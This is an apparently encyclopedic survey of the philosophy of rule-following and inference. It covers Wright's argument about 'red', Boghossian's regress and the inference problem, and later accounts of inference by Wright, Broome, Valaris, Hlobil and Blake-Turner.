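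By 2007 Wright thought that the argument about "red" justified Wittgenstein in not replacing platonism with a better theory of the same kind. Platonists and communitarians both try to describe the facts about what rules require in a way that explains how people keep track of those facts. In castling, a player has a view about what the rule requires, which she can state separately from her view of the board. In a basic case, such as judging that a tomato is red, the speaker has no such separate view. Her judgement doesn't result from her appreciating some fact about the rule for "red", so there is nothing for either theory to explain.

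It is doubtful that the argument supports this conclusion. Even if no fact about the rule guides a child when she calls a tomato red, she would still be making a mistake if she called a lemon red, whether or not everyone around her agreed, and one can still ask what makes it a mistake. In *Rails Invisibly Laid to Infinity*, Dodd (2023) distinguishes how people manage to follow a rule from what determines its requirements, and objects that McDowell's later work explains only the first. Wright's argument seems open to the same objection.

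Dodd is also a quietist, but for a different reason. He thinks that a rule is a certain pattern of correct use, so nothing outside the rule has to determine what it requires. On this view, 1002 is the right number to write after 1000 because the rule is "add two". Wright had considered a similar reply, which compares asking what makes a number correct with asking what gives a geometrical figure its shape. He objected that a person can create a figure by drawing it, whereas a person who lays down a rule somehow gives instructions for situations she does not think about. If rules by definition contain such instructions, it becomes puzzling how there can be any rules. Dodd does not find this puzzling. He thinks that human nature and training explain which rules people follow, and that if these had been different, people might have followed a rule on which 1004 came next. But in his view they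 play no part in determining what a given rule requires.

This is a convincing account of why 1004 is wrong, given that the rule is "add two". All the difficulty then lies in explaining how finite training can lead a pupil to follow that rule and not a similar one, which is the question Kripke's sceptic raised. Dodd acknowledges that he only sketches an answer.

### The regress of rational beliefs

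In his 2012 replies, Wright presents a form of the minor-premise problem that doesn't involve learning words. It starts from what Boghossian calls the "Rulish" picture of belief, on which every rational belief comes from following a good rule about what to believe. The nurse follows the rule "if the strip is red, believe that the patient has a fever". Even if this is an excellent rule, her belief about the fever is rational only if her belief that the strip is red is also rational, and not merely a guess.

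On the Rulish picture, her belief about the colour is rational only if it came from following some other rule, such as "if something looks red in daylight, believe that it is red". To apply this rule she needs a further minor premise, that the strip looks red and that it is daylight, which she must also believe rationally. So she needs another rule, with another minor premise. She can't arrive at any rational belief without first arriving at a different one, so she can never begin.

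This regress and the argument about "red" both concern the minor premise, but they rest on different assumptions. The argument about "red" depends on whether a learner could have the concept in her minor premise. The regress is about whether accepting the premise could be rational, so it would arise even for a creature born with every concept it would ever need. Someone who believes that many beliefs are rational without any rule can escape the regress, but she still faces the argument about "red" if she thinks that people use words by following rules.

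Wright also distinguishes the regress from Boghossian's inference problem, which concerns the step from the premises to the conclusion. A philosopher who denied that inferring is a kind of rule-following would have an answer to Boghossian, but would still have to explain where the nurse got a rational premise.

The regress closely resembles a much older one, in which each belief needs the support of another. Philosophers have traditionally stopped the older regress by holding that some beliefs are rational without being based on other beliefs. The nurse might believe that the strip is red because it looks red to her, without forming any belief about how it looks. Her experience would then take the place of the minor premise, and since having an experience is neither rational nor irrational, no further question about its rationality would arise. Wright notes that Christopher Peacocke's theory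 of concepts stops the regress in this way. The regress therefore shows that not every rational belief can come from following a rule in the way that the modus ponens model describes, but it does not threaten rational belief as such.

Wright thinks it would be a major loss to give up the idea that people form their beliefs in the light of reasons, and he illustrates the loss with an example from ethics. A woman who dives into a river to save a child, having weighed the danger and accepted it, is brave. If she had dived in without a thought for the danger, she would have done the same thing but been reckless. If rationality were just a tendency to believe the right things in the right circumstances, no similar distinction would apply to beliefs. The loss would be smaller if only the most basic beliefs were formed without the guidance of reasons, because there would still be a difference between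 a nurse who infers the fever from the strip and one who guesses it.

### Thought before language

Many philosophers would reject the argument about "red" because it assumes that a child can't have the concept of red before she has a word for it. Wright observes with regret that many contemporary philosophers of mind no longer feel obliged to think of language as providing the raw materials of thought, and he allows that there may be some thought without language. In a 1989 passage that Reiland quotes, Boghossian set out two views of how thought and language are related. On the "Gricean" picture, named after Paul Grice, words get their meanings from thoughts. On the "Sellarsian" picture, named after Wilfrid Sellars, thoughts get their contents from the meanings of words.

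A Gricean can fill the gap in Wright's rule with "red". The child thinks that the tomato is red, has learned that English speakers call red things "red", and concludes that "red" is the word to use. Work by Tyler Burge, which Reiland also discusses, offers this view some support. Burge holds that people inherit some of their capacities to represent the world through evolution. The mind represents things as bodies, rather than as something more contrived, because evolution selected it to do so. Perhaps the same is true of how it represents colours. But to reason as the model describes, the child also needs a concept that she can use in a premise. A bee can tell one colour from another, but it presumably can't combine the thought that a flower is blue with a general rule and draw a conclusion.

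If she has one, then she has an application reason for the word "red", namely that the tomato is red, and Wright is mistaken about words. But Wright suggests in a footnote that her thought that the tomato is red would also be blind, or held without a reason, because a person cannot base every application of a concept on thoughts that involve other concepts. He leaves it open whether applying a concept in thought counts as following a rule.

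If thought involves following rules, the Gricean has only moved basic rule-following from speech to thought. If it doesn't, all rule-following might fit the modus ponens model, and the judgements people make without reasons would belong to something more basic than following rules. In either case, people make some judgements they can't support with a prior judgement. This conclusion is weaker than Wright's, but it doesn't depend on whether thought or language comes first.

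### Experience as a reason

A person might also have a reason that is not a judgement. John McDowell argued in *Mind and World* (1994) that perceptual experience already has conceptual content. When someone looks at a ripe tomato in good light, her experience presents it as red, and she accepts this when she judges that it is red. She has a reason for her judgement without needing a general premise about how red things look.

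Wright thinks that anyone who insists that experience provides reasons for basic judgements must adopt McDowell's view. If the experience did not have conceptual content, it might cause someone to say "red", but it would be unclear how the experience could make saying so reasonable. If it got that content through some principle linking sensations to concepts, the person would need the principle as a premise, and the modus ponens model would return. Saharrea lists Peacocke and Burge among the philosophers who reject the first of these claims and believe that an experience can justify a judgement even though its content is not conceptual.

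If, as McDowell holds, experience directly gives a speaker her reason for calling something red, then the rule for "red" plays no part in that reason. Wright concludes that her judgement would not be a case of rule-following.

Critics have often objected that babies and animals have experiences too, although they seem to lack the necessary concepts. It is also unclear which concepts can figure in experience. An experience might present something as red, but presumably not as a Geiger counter, and nobody has given a principled account of the difference. Wright has a more basic doubt. If an experience is to give someone a reason for a judgement, it must have its content independently of that judgement. But then the concept of red seems to apply to what she sees without her having applied it. This is uncomfortably close to the platonist idea that a rule settles new cases independently of the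 people who use it. Wright raises this worry but leaves it for another occasion.

McDowell could reply that the concept got into her experience through her education. On his view, as Dodd describes it, training in a language becomes second nature to people, so that certain ways of applying words strike them as natural. An adult who has judged the colours of thousands of things might therefore see a tomato as red before she makes any judgement about it. Her experience would depend on her history of judging colours, but not on her judgement about the tomato. This seems a fair answer for adults, but a child in her first lessons has no such history. She would have to start calling things red before her experience could give her a reason to.

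## 2005 to 2012: Boghossian's inference problem

In three papers published between 2005 and 2012, Boghossian argued that a natural account of how people apply rules, together with an equally natural view of inference, makes it impossible to follow any rule. On that account, a follower who has a good minor premise, whether from experience or from reasoning, still has to infer what to do from that premise and the rule. For example, an office worker whose policy is to answer email on receipt sees that an email has just arrived and that it calls for an answer, and she infers from the policy and this fact that she must answer now. Wright named the difficulty the Inference problem.

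### From Pettit's intentions to the rules of belief

Boghossian first gave the argument in 2005, in the last few pages of his discussion of Philip Pettit. Pettit took following a rule to be intentional and found it puzzling that anyone could have the required intention. The rule for addition covers more pairs of numbers than anyone could survey, yet a person who intends to follow it must be able to tell fairly directly what it requires. Boghossian saw no special puzzle here, since Pettit was willing to assume that people have beliefs and intentions with definite contents. Someone who can think "if an email has arrived, the computer has made a noise" can surely also think "if an email has arrived, answer it!" If she forms that intention and acts because of it, she seems to have done everything that following the rule involves.

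Boghossian had held much the same view in 1989, but by 2005 he thought it got matters "exactly wrong". This was mainly because he found what he later called the Rulish picture of belief appealing. On that picture, modus ponens is one of the rules that people follow in forming rational beliefs. If following a rule always means acting on an intention, then anyone who reasons by modus ponens must be acting on an intention to conform to it. He argued that no one could act on that intention without already using modus ponens.

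In *Epistemic Rules* Boghossian made this picture of belief his main subject. One of its rules permits people to believe what they seem to see. Another permits them to believe that all Fs are G once they have observed enough Fs and found them all to be G. He finds the picture compelling because people who have learned only a limited amount can form rational beliefs about any number of new situations. Someone who knows almost nothing about mitochondria can still be sure that mitochondria are mitochondria. Without knowing what the terms mean in physics, she can also tell that if a Malament–Hogarth space-time has no Cauchy surface, and this is a Malament–Hogarth space-time, then it has no Cauchy surface. Boghossian thinks the only plausible explanation is that she has accepted a general rule about anything of that form.

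He also found it hard to state such rules. One might be "if it looks to you as if it is raining, you may rationally believe that it is raining". According to the picture, the look is not enough to make the belief rational, because the person must also follow the rule. But according to the rule, the look is enough. The rule is therefore false, and the picture implies that people must follow false rules to have rational beliefs. A command such as "if it looks as if it is raining, believe that it is!" avoids this problem because commands are neither true nor false, but Boghossian had other reasons to doubt that rules of belief are commands. He left the matter unsolved. The regress arises however one states the rules, and by 2012 he was using it against Wright's Intention View as an account of rule-following in general.

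### Three rounds of the email rule

For the sake of argument, Boghossian grants the Intention View nearly everything it needs. The office worker's intentions have definite contents, nobody has to explain those contents in physical terms, and there is no doubt about which rule she accepts. He then asks how she acts on it. Since the rule is conditional, she must think, however fleetingly, that its condition holds:

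- **Intention:** If an email that calls for an answer has just arrived, answer it immediately.
- **Premise:** An email that calls for an answer has just arrived.
- **Conclusion:** Answer it immediately.
- **Inference rule:** From "if C, do A" and C, conclude "do A".

Boghossian calls the inference rule MP*. In 2005 he had called it modus ponens, but modus ponens connects statements, and the email rule is a command.

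He holds that making an inference is itself a case of following a rule. The worker is therefore following MP* as well as the email rule. On the Intention View, she can do this only if she has an intention with MP* as its content and infers from it what to do. Boghossian describes this second round without writing it out. It would go roughly like this:

- **Intention:** If you accept something of the form "if C, do A", and you accept C, conclude "do A".
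- **Premise:** I accept "if an email that calls for an answer has just arrived, answer it immediately", and I accept that one has.
- **Conclusion:** Conclude "answer it immediately".
- **Inference rule:** MP*.

She has now used MP* again, this time to get from a general intention about reasoning to an instruction about this piece of reasoning. To follow it here too, she needs a third round:

- **Intention:** The same as in the second round.
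- **Premise:** I accept the intention and the premise of the second round, which have the forms "if C, do A" and C.
- **Conclusion:** Conclude "conclude 'answer it immediately'".
- **Inference rule:** MP*.

She can't draw the conclusion about the email until she has drawn the one in the second round, and she can't draw that until she has drawn the one in the third. There is always another round to complete first, so she never answers the email.

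Wright, who illustrates the regress with the rule for castling, explains why the worker would have to make infinitely many different inferences, rather than one inference that philosophers can describe in more and more complicated ways. The general rule about reasoning stays the same from the second round on, but each round has a new premise and a new conclusion. "Answer it immediately" is about an email, while "conclude 'answer it immediately'" is about what the worker should think, so drawing the second conclusion is a different act from drawing the first, and no easier. To follow one rule, she would have to complete an infinite series of such acts, which philosophers call a supertask and which people can't do. Other infinite series are harmless because they don't require anyone to act. If it is true that an email has arrived, then it is true that this is true, and so on, but nobody has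 to do anything to bring about the further truths.

### Bad rules as well as good ones

In 2005 Boghossian introduced the second round by reminding readers of Carroll, and he wrote modus ponens as an extra line above the conclusion, much as Achilles adds lines to his notebook. *Epistemic Rules* distinguishes his argument from Carroll's, which he takes to be about how anyone could justify her belief that modus ponens is a good rule. His own is about how anyone can follow a rule of inference at all, good or bad.

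His example of a bad rule is affirming the consequent, the fallacy of reasoning from "if P, then Q" and Q to P. Suppose a man believes that if it rained in the night, the street is wet. He sees that the street is wet and concludes that it rained, although someone may have washed the street. Nobody wants to justify his rule, but he still has to apply it correctly to reach a conclusion about last night. On the Intention View, he must notice that his two beliefs have the form the rule requires and infer that he is to conclude that it rained. He makes this inference by MP*, so from the second round on his regress is the same as the office worker's.

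This description of Carroll is questionable because the Tortoise never asks whether modus ponens is a good rule. It just fails to draw the conclusion, so its predicament is closer to the office worker's than Boghossian suggests. But the office worker, unlike Achilles, has not agreed to add a premise. Her further rounds result from views about what it is to accept a rule and what it is to infer.

### Five claims that cannot all be true

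To show exactly which assumptions produce the regress, Boghossian sets out five claims. In plain words, they are:

1. People can follow rules.
2. To follow a rule is to act on one's acceptance of it.
3. To accept a rule is to have an intention, or some other state of mind, with the general rule as its content.
4. To act on such a state in a particular case, one has to infer what it calls for there.
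5. To infer is to follow a rule.

Nobody can complete an infinite series of acts, so at least one of these claims is false. Replacing intentions with beliefs does not avoid the regress, and neither does supposing that the inferences take place in a part of the brain.

Boghossian wants to avoid the sceptical conclusion that people cannot follow rules. He also regards acting on one's acceptance of a rule as the least that anyone could mean by "following a rule". Without this condition, nothing would distinguish following a rule from conforming to it.

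Boghossian thinks the concept of deductive inference implies that to infer is to follow a rule. On his view, a person must have a general reason for her conclusion to count as deducing it. For example, she accepts that mitochondria are mitochondria because of the form of the statement, and she would accept any other statement of that form for the same reason. Wright and Reiland nevertheless consider the claim that inferring is following a rule the most promising one to reject.

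Boghossian calls it "virtually platitudinous" that acting on a general intention requires an inference. He asks how "whenever C, do A" could be someone's reason for doing A unless she inferred from C that A was called for.

The remaining claim is that accepting a rule is having an intention or a similar state of mind, and Boghossian at first gives it up. The worker can still have an intention about email, because Boghossian denies only that people accept every rule in this way. If they accept MP* in some other way, the regress stops after the first round.

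### Whether acting on an intention takes an inference

Boghossian supports his near-platitude with a rhetorical question, but there is some reason to doubt it. Someone who intends to answer a particular email now doesn't have to infer anything from her intention before she starts typing, because intentions lead people to act. If a particular intention can lead directly to action, perhaps a general one can too, once the person believes that its condition holds. For example, a driver who always stops for petrol when the warning light comes on may see the light and turn into the next petrol station without having the further thought "stop for petrol now".

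The driver's lack of any conscious thought of this kind proves little, since Boghossian allows the thoughts involved to be fleeting. She could also give reasons for turning in, namely that the light came on and that her policy is to stop when it does. Reasons that jointly support an act look very much like premises. Reiland similarly observes that the step from the intention and the premise to the conclusion seems to be an inference because people take the first two to support the third. Wright asks how anyone could follow a general rule through a series of cases without inferring what it requires in each.

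These points show that something has to connect the general rule with the particular case. They don't show that the connection is an inference of the kind that requires a further rule. Boghossian seems to need different senses of "infer" for different claims:

- If every rational step from a policy and a belief to an act counts as an inference, then the driver clearly infers, but it is not clear that she follows a rule about how to infer.
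- If only reasoning guided by a rule of inference counts, then inferring is following a rule by definition, but it is not clear that the driver infers.

In *Epistemic Rules* Boghossian wrote that acting on a general state of mind involves "some sort of deductive inference". He removed the word "deductive" in his 2012 paper, but his reason for thinking that inference follows rules was still about deduction. The worker's step to "answer it immediately" is not obviously a deduction, because a deduction normally passes truth from its premises to its conclusion, and a command can't be true. Boghossian could reply that her step is so similar to modus ponens that the two must work alike. This is reasonable, but his examples of modus ponens show only that people respond to the form of an argument, which someone might do without following a rule about arguments of that form. The claim that to infer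 is to follow a rule is therefore probably the weakest of the five.

Wright points out that a narrower definition of "inference" would not solve the problem by itself. A person must somehow apply a general rule to a new case, and whatever we call this process, it can't always involve following another rule.

### Blindness in §219

Boghossian thinks that Wittgenstein also came to reject the view that accepting a rule always consists in having an intention or something like it. Boghossian points out that in §219 of the *Investigations*, Wittgenstein asks how it would help if a rule had a meaning that settles every step, rather than how the rule could get such a meaning, which is the question Kripke's interpretation would lead one to expect.

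On Boghossian's reading, even a perfect understanding of the rule would not help, because the follower would still have to apply it. The office worker's intention settles what she is to do about every email she will ever receive, but she still has to apply it to each particular email. Like Wright, Boghossian takes Wittgenstein's regress of interpretations to be about how a general content could guide someone who understands it perfectly, without a further rule for applying it.

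Boghossian says that if accepting a rule were always having an intention, rule-following would be "fully sighted", because the follower would always act on some recognition of what the rule required. The regress shows that this is impossible, so some rule-following must be blind. Wright uses "blind" differently, for someone who has no prior judgement that the rule's condition holds. The office worker has judged that it holds, since she has seen the email, so she is not following the email rule blindly in Wright's sense. But if she goes on to "answer it immediately" without consulting any intention about how to reason, she is following MP* blindly in Boghossian's sense.

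If a colleague asked this worker why the policy and the email together meant that she had to reply, she might only be able to repeat that this was the policy and that an email had come. Stating MP* for her would not help her follow the policy, because she would have to apply MP* to the case, and she could do that only if she could already reason this way.

Boghossian admits that it is hard to be confident about any interpretation of such cryptic remarks. Section 219 does not mention inference, so the main support for his reading is that it makes sense of Wittgenstein's question.

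### Why acceptance is not a disposition

If the worker does not accept MP* by having an intention, perhaps she accepts it by having a disposition. On this view, to accept MP* is to be disposed to conclude "do A" whenever one accepts "if C, do A" and C. The regress would then stop, because a person does not have to infer that she should do what she is disposed to do, just as a glass does not have to infer that it should break. Boghossian rejects the view partly because he accepts Kripke's objections about finitude and error. He also argues that accepting a rule explains and rationalises the disposition to conform to it, so acceptance cannot be that disposition, since nothing can explain or rationalise itself. Suppose a phone call interrupts a woman who accepts modus ponens just as she is about to conclude that the pianist Martha Argerich is playing today. She was disposed to draw the conclusion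 but didn't, and Boghossian would say that her acceptance of modus ponens explains and rationalises this disposition.

The argument about explanation is not decisive. When the phone rings, the woman has a disposition to draw one conclusion about one concert. A philosopher who identifies accepting modus ponens with a disposition means a general disposition, covering all premises of the right form. A general disposition can explain a particular one without explaining itself. For example, a vase's fragility explains why it is disposed to break if it falls off a particular shelf.

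The argument is more convincing about rationalisation. Suppose a gambler notices that he tends to bet on black after a run of reds. This doesn't make betting on black now reasonable even from his own point of view, because he may regard the tendency as a bad habit. If he accepts a rule that tells him to bet on black, the bet does make sense from his point of view, and a mere disposition does not seem to have this effect. Boghossian would not use the argument against someone who attributes the disposition to a mechanism in the brain, since such a mechanism does not have to make anything reasonable. He thinks the finitude and error objections would still apply.

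### The antinomy

Boghossian now has no account of what it is to accept the most basic rules. Because of the regress, accepting them can't consist in having an intention or any similar state of mind, and he thinks it can't consist in having a disposition either. He rejects the sceptical conclusion that nobody follows rules, which he considers false of reasoning in general and unintelligible in the case of deduction. If to deduce is to follow a rule, and nobody follows rules, then nobody deduces anything. In that case the sceptic did not deduce her view from claims about acceptance and inference, though that is how she argued for it.

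In 2012 Boghossian, borrowing Kant's phrase, called this an "antinomy of pure reason", meaning that we both must and cannot make sense of someone following a rule. The only way out he could see was to return to the claim he had called almost a platitude and suppose that a general rule can be a person's reason for doing something without any inference in between. Tyler Burge had urged this idea on him in conversation. Boghossian was not sure it made sense, and Wright found it too difficult to accept.

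The objection to scepticism shows that the sceptic can't consistently give the argument as her reason for being a sceptic. It does not prove that people follow rules, since scepticism could be true even if nobody could have reached it by reasoning. The objection also depends on the claim that to infer is to follow a rule. If the sceptic denied that claim, she could say that she had deduced her conclusion without following any rule. But she would then have rejected one of the five claims that produced the regress, and she would no longer have a reason to be a sceptic.

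## 2012 to 2026: Accounts of inference that do not make it rule-following

Wright and Reiland think the most promising way to avoid Boghossian's regress is to deny that inferring is a kind of rule-following. But anyone who does so has to explain what inferring is. One thought can lead to another without the thinker inferring anything, and rules of inference seemed to explain the difference.

### The Taking Condition

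Boghossian (2012), in *What is inference?*, gives the example of waking up one morning and remembering that it rained in the night. He knows that if it rained, the streets are wet, so he concludes that they are wet and chooses his shoes accordingly. The inference takes him almost no effort, but he makes it himself and can become aware of why he made it. He sets aside automatic processes in the brain, such as those that turn a person towards a sudden sound.

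A person's beliefs can cause him to form another belief without his inferring it from them. Alvin Plantinga imagines that he sees Aline, and his belief that he sees her makes him drop his coffee. The coffee stains his shirt, and he comes to believe that his shirt is stained, but he has not inferred this from Aline's presence. Boghossian thinks that even direct causation is not enough for inference. A depressive who thinks "I am having so much fun" may always go straight on to think how much suffering there is in the world, without inferring the second thought from the first.

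Boghossian finds the missing element in a remark by the logician Gottlob Frege and calls it the Taking Condition. Someone who infers must take her premises to support her conclusion, and must draw the conclusion because of this. A mathematician would be upset to learn that her premises only make her conclusion likely, while a scientist might not mind. The condition helps to explain this difference, since the two took their premises to support their conclusions in different ways. It also explains why an ordinary person can't simply infer Fermat's last theorem from the axioms of arithmetic, even if he is willing to be irrational. Without the proof, he can't take the axioms to support the theorem.

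Boghossian doubts that taking premises to support a conclusion is simply believing that they do. In his example, Luke and Drew are playing hide-and-seek. Luke sees Drew's bicycle leaning against a tree and thinks that Drew would not have left it there if he were hiding behind that tree, so he must be behind the hedge. Luke seems to be reasoning, yet he may have no idea what a premise is, or what it is for one thing to follow from another.

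Luke may need only a simpler belief, that if his premises are true then Drew is behind the hedge, but this proposal faces a problem whether the belief is a premise or stays in the background. If it is another premise, Luke is in Achilles' position, having added to his list of premises without reaching the conclusion. If it stays in the background, Boghossian would have to explain how it differs from a belief on which the conclusion rests, which is what he wanted an account of inference to explain.

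Following a rule looked more promising. Someone who follows the email rule treats the arrival of an email as a reason to answer it, so she doesn't need a separate belief that it is one. People can also follow rules they can't state precisely, which fits the fact that a reasoner often can't say exactly how her premises support her conclusion. On this view, Luke could infer from the bicycle by following a rule he couldn't explain.

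This leads back to the regress. Boghossian still holds that inferring is following a rule, and concludes that rule-following is a primitive notion, one that nobody can analyse in other terms. He also gives up part of his earlier account of blind reasoning. If people infer by taking one thing to support another, they must already understand "if" when they reason with it, so their willingness to use modus ponens can't be what gives them the concept. In a later paper he returns to hide-and-seek, with Jack and Jill as the players, and observes that even his own inference about the rain seems to involve no state of taking, because the conclusion comes immediately.

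### Wright's dilemma

Wright (2013), in *Comment on Paul Boghossian, "What is inference"*, argues that the Taking Condition can't hold for every inference. If a person takes premises to support a conclusion, she or a mechanism in her brain must be in a state with the content that the premises support the conclusion. Wright asks whether this content is general or specific.

- **General content:** Luke takes it that any step of a certain kind is a good one. To be guided by this, he has to recognise that his present step is of that kind and conclude that it is a good one. That is another inference, for which he needs another taking.
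- **Specific content:** Luke takes it that these facts about Drew, the bicycle and the tree support this conclusion. But he can make any number of inferences that he has never made before, just as he can understand sentences he has never heard. He can't have a ready-made state for each of them, so he must derive each one from something more general, and that is another inference.

The second half of the dilemma is less secure than the first. Perhaps a mechanism in Luke's brain produces the specific state without inferring anything. Wright allows for this, but replies that Luke or his brain would then make at least one rational step without any taking to approve it. If there can be one such step, he sees no reason to deny that Luke's inference about Drew is another. He concludes that philosophers should drop the Taking Condition. McHugh and Way (2016) also question the condition in *Against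 the Taking Condition*.

Boghossian could answer that Luke draws the conclusion himself, whereas the mechanism's step only happens in him. So Wright still has to show that a person can do something for a reason without taking it to be a reason.

### Inferring as acting for a reason

Boghossian considered the idea that a person infers if he would cite his premises when asked why he believes the conclusion. He rejected it because what someone would say afterwards can't make it true that his premises moved him at the time. Wright agrees, but thinks the idea was nearly right. In his view, whether a person infers depends on what his reasons are, and his readiness to cite them is only good evidence of this.

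On Wright's Simple Proposal, a person infers a conclusion from premises when she accepts the premises, comes to accept the conclusion, and does so for the reason that she accepts the premises. Her acceptance of the premises must be her only reason. Someone who comes to believe in God partly because he wants the rewards of believing, as in Pascal's wager, has not inferred that God exists. The depressive has not made an inference either, because his thought about having fun is not his reason for the thought about suffering.

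Wright supports the proposal by comparing inference with action. A woman wants a beer, believes there is a six-pack in the fridge, and goes to the kitchen. Her desire and belief are her reasons for going, and fully explain why she goes. She does not also have to think they are good reasons. A child or a clever dog can act for reasons without having the concept of a reason.

Suppose instead that she has the same desire and belief, has no reason to stay where she is, and still doesn't move. She has violated a norm that Wright calls Anti-Akrasia ("akrasia" is Greek for weakness of will). It requires people to do what they believe will satisfy their desires, unless they have an overriding reason not to. But people who go to the fridge don't follow this norm the way they might follow a policy about email. If it were a rule that people could accept or reject, someone who had never accepted it could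 have ordinary beliefs and desires but regularly fail to act on them. Wright thinks this makes no sense, because there would be no basis for saying that such a person wanted a beer. A chess player, in contrast, could repeatedly castle wrongly and still be trying to follow the rule for castling.

He thinks that rules of inference apply to basic reasoning in the same way. Modus tollens permits someone to conclude "not P" from "if P, then Q" and "not Q". Luke believes that if Drew were behind the tree, the bicycle would not be there, and he sees that it is. This fully explains why he thinks that Drew is somewhere else. Luke does not need to accept modus tollens, even in some hidden part of his mind, because reasoning more or less in accordance with it is part of having such beliefs at all.

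Wright admits that unsound reasoning is a difficulty for the proposal. Some people regularly "deny the antecedent". For example, they accept that if it rained then the street is wet, and that it did not rain, and they conclude that the street is not wet. People who never reason this way also have beliefs about rain and streets, so the habit can't be part of having those beliefs. The comparison with Anti-Akrasia therefore doesn't explain what makes the step an inference, rather than one thought regularly coming after another. Boghossian can easily answer that these people are following a bad rule. Wright can say only that their reason for drawing the conclusion is that they accept the premises, and he has no account of what makes something a person's reason.

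Hlobil, in *Against Boghossian, Wright, and Broome on Inference*, objects that Wright also can't explain why it is irrational to make an inference one thinks is bad. If Luke said, "His bicycle is by the tree, so he's behind the hedge, but that's a bad inference," he would seem to be contradicting himself. Wright could reply that it is just as irrational to act for a reason one thinks is bad, but Hlobil points out that Wright hasn't explained this either. Boghossian has a similar problem. He would have to say that it is irrational to follow a rule in a way one thinks incorrect, but he treats rule-following as primitive and so doesn't explain why.

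Valaris raises another worry about Wright's comparison in *What Reasoning Might Be*. According to a tradition that goes back to Elizabeth Anscombe, intentional actions are those for which the agent can answer the question "why?" Valaris thinks this view would bring back the Taking Condition. But Luke could answer "because his bicycle is there" without any view about whether that was a good reason.

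### Broome on what seems right

In *Comments on Boghossian*, Broome (2012) accepts that inferring is following a rule but denies that following a rule always requires an inference. He thinks that to follow a rule is to act on a disposition both to do something and for doing it to seem right relative to that rule. Suppose a man who knows his tables answers "54" when asked for 9 times 6. This seems right to him, which partly means that he would change his mind if he checked the answer, perhaps by subtracting 6 from 60, and it no longer seemed right. If he were instead asked for a random number and picked 125, he would have nothing to check.

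Broome also uses openness to correction to separate reasoning from mere causation. Someone who infers that the streets are wet is open to correction about that step, and the depressive presumably is not. But the reasoner need not think she has any reason to follow the rule. Broome gives the example of a person who avoids stepping on the lines in the pavement and may scold himself for playing such a childish game.

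The disposition Broome describes is more complex than the one Boghossian rejected, but Kripke's error problem still seems to apply to it. Broome cautiously suggests that an answer is right relative to a rule if it would generally seem right to the person when she checked it. Smith, who regularly forgets to carry, might check 19 + 19 several times and get 28 each time. On Broome's suggestion, her answer would then be right relative to the rule she was following, and that rule would not be addition.

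Hlobil argues that there must be more to inferring than a step's seeming right. Something can seem right to a person who believes that it isn't, without her being irrational. In the Müller-Lyer illusion, for example, two lines of the same length still look unequal to someone who has measured them. But a person would be irrational if she drew an inference while believing that it was a bad one.

*Inferential transitions*, by Jake Quilty-Dunn and Eric Mandelbaum, also gives rules a role in inference, but treats them as part of the mind's architecture. On this view, a thinker implicitly takes her premises to support her conclusion when such a rule guides the transition, and explicitly does so when she is also disposed to endorse it. This fits automatic thinking well. Boghossian would probably object that the rule then guides a mechanism, not the person who reasons.

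### Ruling out possibilities

Valaris accepts the Taking Condition but thinks that rules are the wrong kind of thing to satisfy it. Modus ponens, as a rule for reasoners, is about what to believe given one's other beliefs. But someone who concludes that Socrates is mortal because he is human is thinking about Socrates, not about their own beliefs. "Whatever is red is coloured" is about the world, but it is a generalisation, not an instruction.

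Valaris replaces rules with the ability to rule out possibilities. To believe something is to rule out the possibilities in which it isn't true. In one of his examples, Alma believes that the roses are red but has never considered whether they are coloured. When she does, she reasons as follows:

1. She has already ruled out every possibility in which the roses are not red.
2. She sees that they could not be red without being coloured, so she rules out that possibility too.
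3. No possibility remains in which the roses are not coloured, so she now believes that they are.

In the second step Alma takes her premise to support her conclusion. Given the first step, this is the same as coming to believe the conclusion, so she doesn't have to infer anything further. A thought that merely caused her to believe that the roses were coloured would not involve seeing that her premise left no alternative.

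As evidence, Valaris cites psychological experiments in which people do much better at a reasoning task about familiar things than at one of the same form about meaningless symbols. He thinks this would be mysterious if they were following formal rules. It is less mysterious if they first have to recognise the form, because that may be harder when the material is unfamiliar.

Matthew Boyle, in a commentary on the paper, doubts that Valaris has got rid of inference. In his example, Boyle sees a figure in the distance who looks like his friend Kendra, but he has just seen Kendra behind him, so he rules out that it is her. He could give a reason, that she could not have got there so fast, and this looks like the kind of reasoning that Valaris wanted to explain. Valaris has to say that in the most basic cases people just see that a possibility is excluded, but Boyle doubts that they see this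 without understanding why. He thinks that taking premises to support a conclusion is a matter of thinking "comprehendingly" rather than having a further thought, though he admits that this doesn't yet clarify it.

### Taking as part of the inference

Hlobil (2019), in *Inferring by Attaching Force*, develops a similar idea. The mathematician G. H. Hardy told his fellow mathematician Srinivasa Ramanujan that he had come in a taxi with a dull number, 1729. Ramanujan replied that it was the smallest number that is the sum of two positive cubes in two different ways (1³ + 12³ and 9³ + 10³). If Ramanujan inferred this from the number in a single step and told Hardy that it followed, Hardy could believe him, but would then be reasoning from two premises, the number and what Ramanujan had told him. He still could not make Ramanujan's inference. Hlobil concludes that taking premises to support a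 conclusion is not a belief, since people can acquire beliefs from what others tell them.

The story suggests a limit to what a teacher can achieve by explanation. Hlobil allows that telling people what follows from what can be part of training them to see the connection, but they have to see it for themselves.

On Hlobil's own account, inferring resembles judging. A person who judges that it is raining thinks it with a certain force, as true, rather than entertaining the thought and adding a second belief that it is true. Similarly, to infer is to attach "inferential force" to a whole argument, made up of premises and a conclusion. Someone who does this while believing the premises can't fail to believe the conclusion, and it would be irrational, even from her own point of view, to think that the inference was bad. Neither has to be true when one thought merely causes another. Taking the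 premises to support the conclusion and inferring it are a single act, so she needs no earlier taking, and no regress begins.

In *The Hereby-Commit Account of Inference*, Blake-Turner (2020) finds the notion of inferential force obscure. In the paper's example, Hermione and Ron both believe that whatever Harry recommends is delicious and that Harry recommends burritos. Hermione infers that burritos are delicious. Ron's beliefs remind him of a new burrito place, whose advertisements lead him to the same conclusion. Even if Ron had already believed that the premises supported the conclusion, that would not have made his musing an inference, since that belief too might only have made him think of the advertisements.

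Blake-Turner proposes that Hermione takes her premises to support her conclusion in the act of drawing it. Someone can take on an obligation by saying "I promise", or just by nodding, without thinking about obligations. Similarly, Hermione commits herself to her premises supporting her conclusion, and other people can criticise her if they don't. If she had inferred that pancakes were delicious from Hagrid's liking them, a friend who agreed that they were delicious could still object to the inference.

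Promising is an imperfect comparison, because a promise depends on words or gestures that other people recognise, while Hermione may keep her reasoning to herself. Blake-Turner holds that whether a step commits her depends on the nature of the step, but doesn't give independent conditions for when a step commits her. The account therefore describes what Hermione is answerable for better than it explains why her step was an inference and Ron's wasn't.

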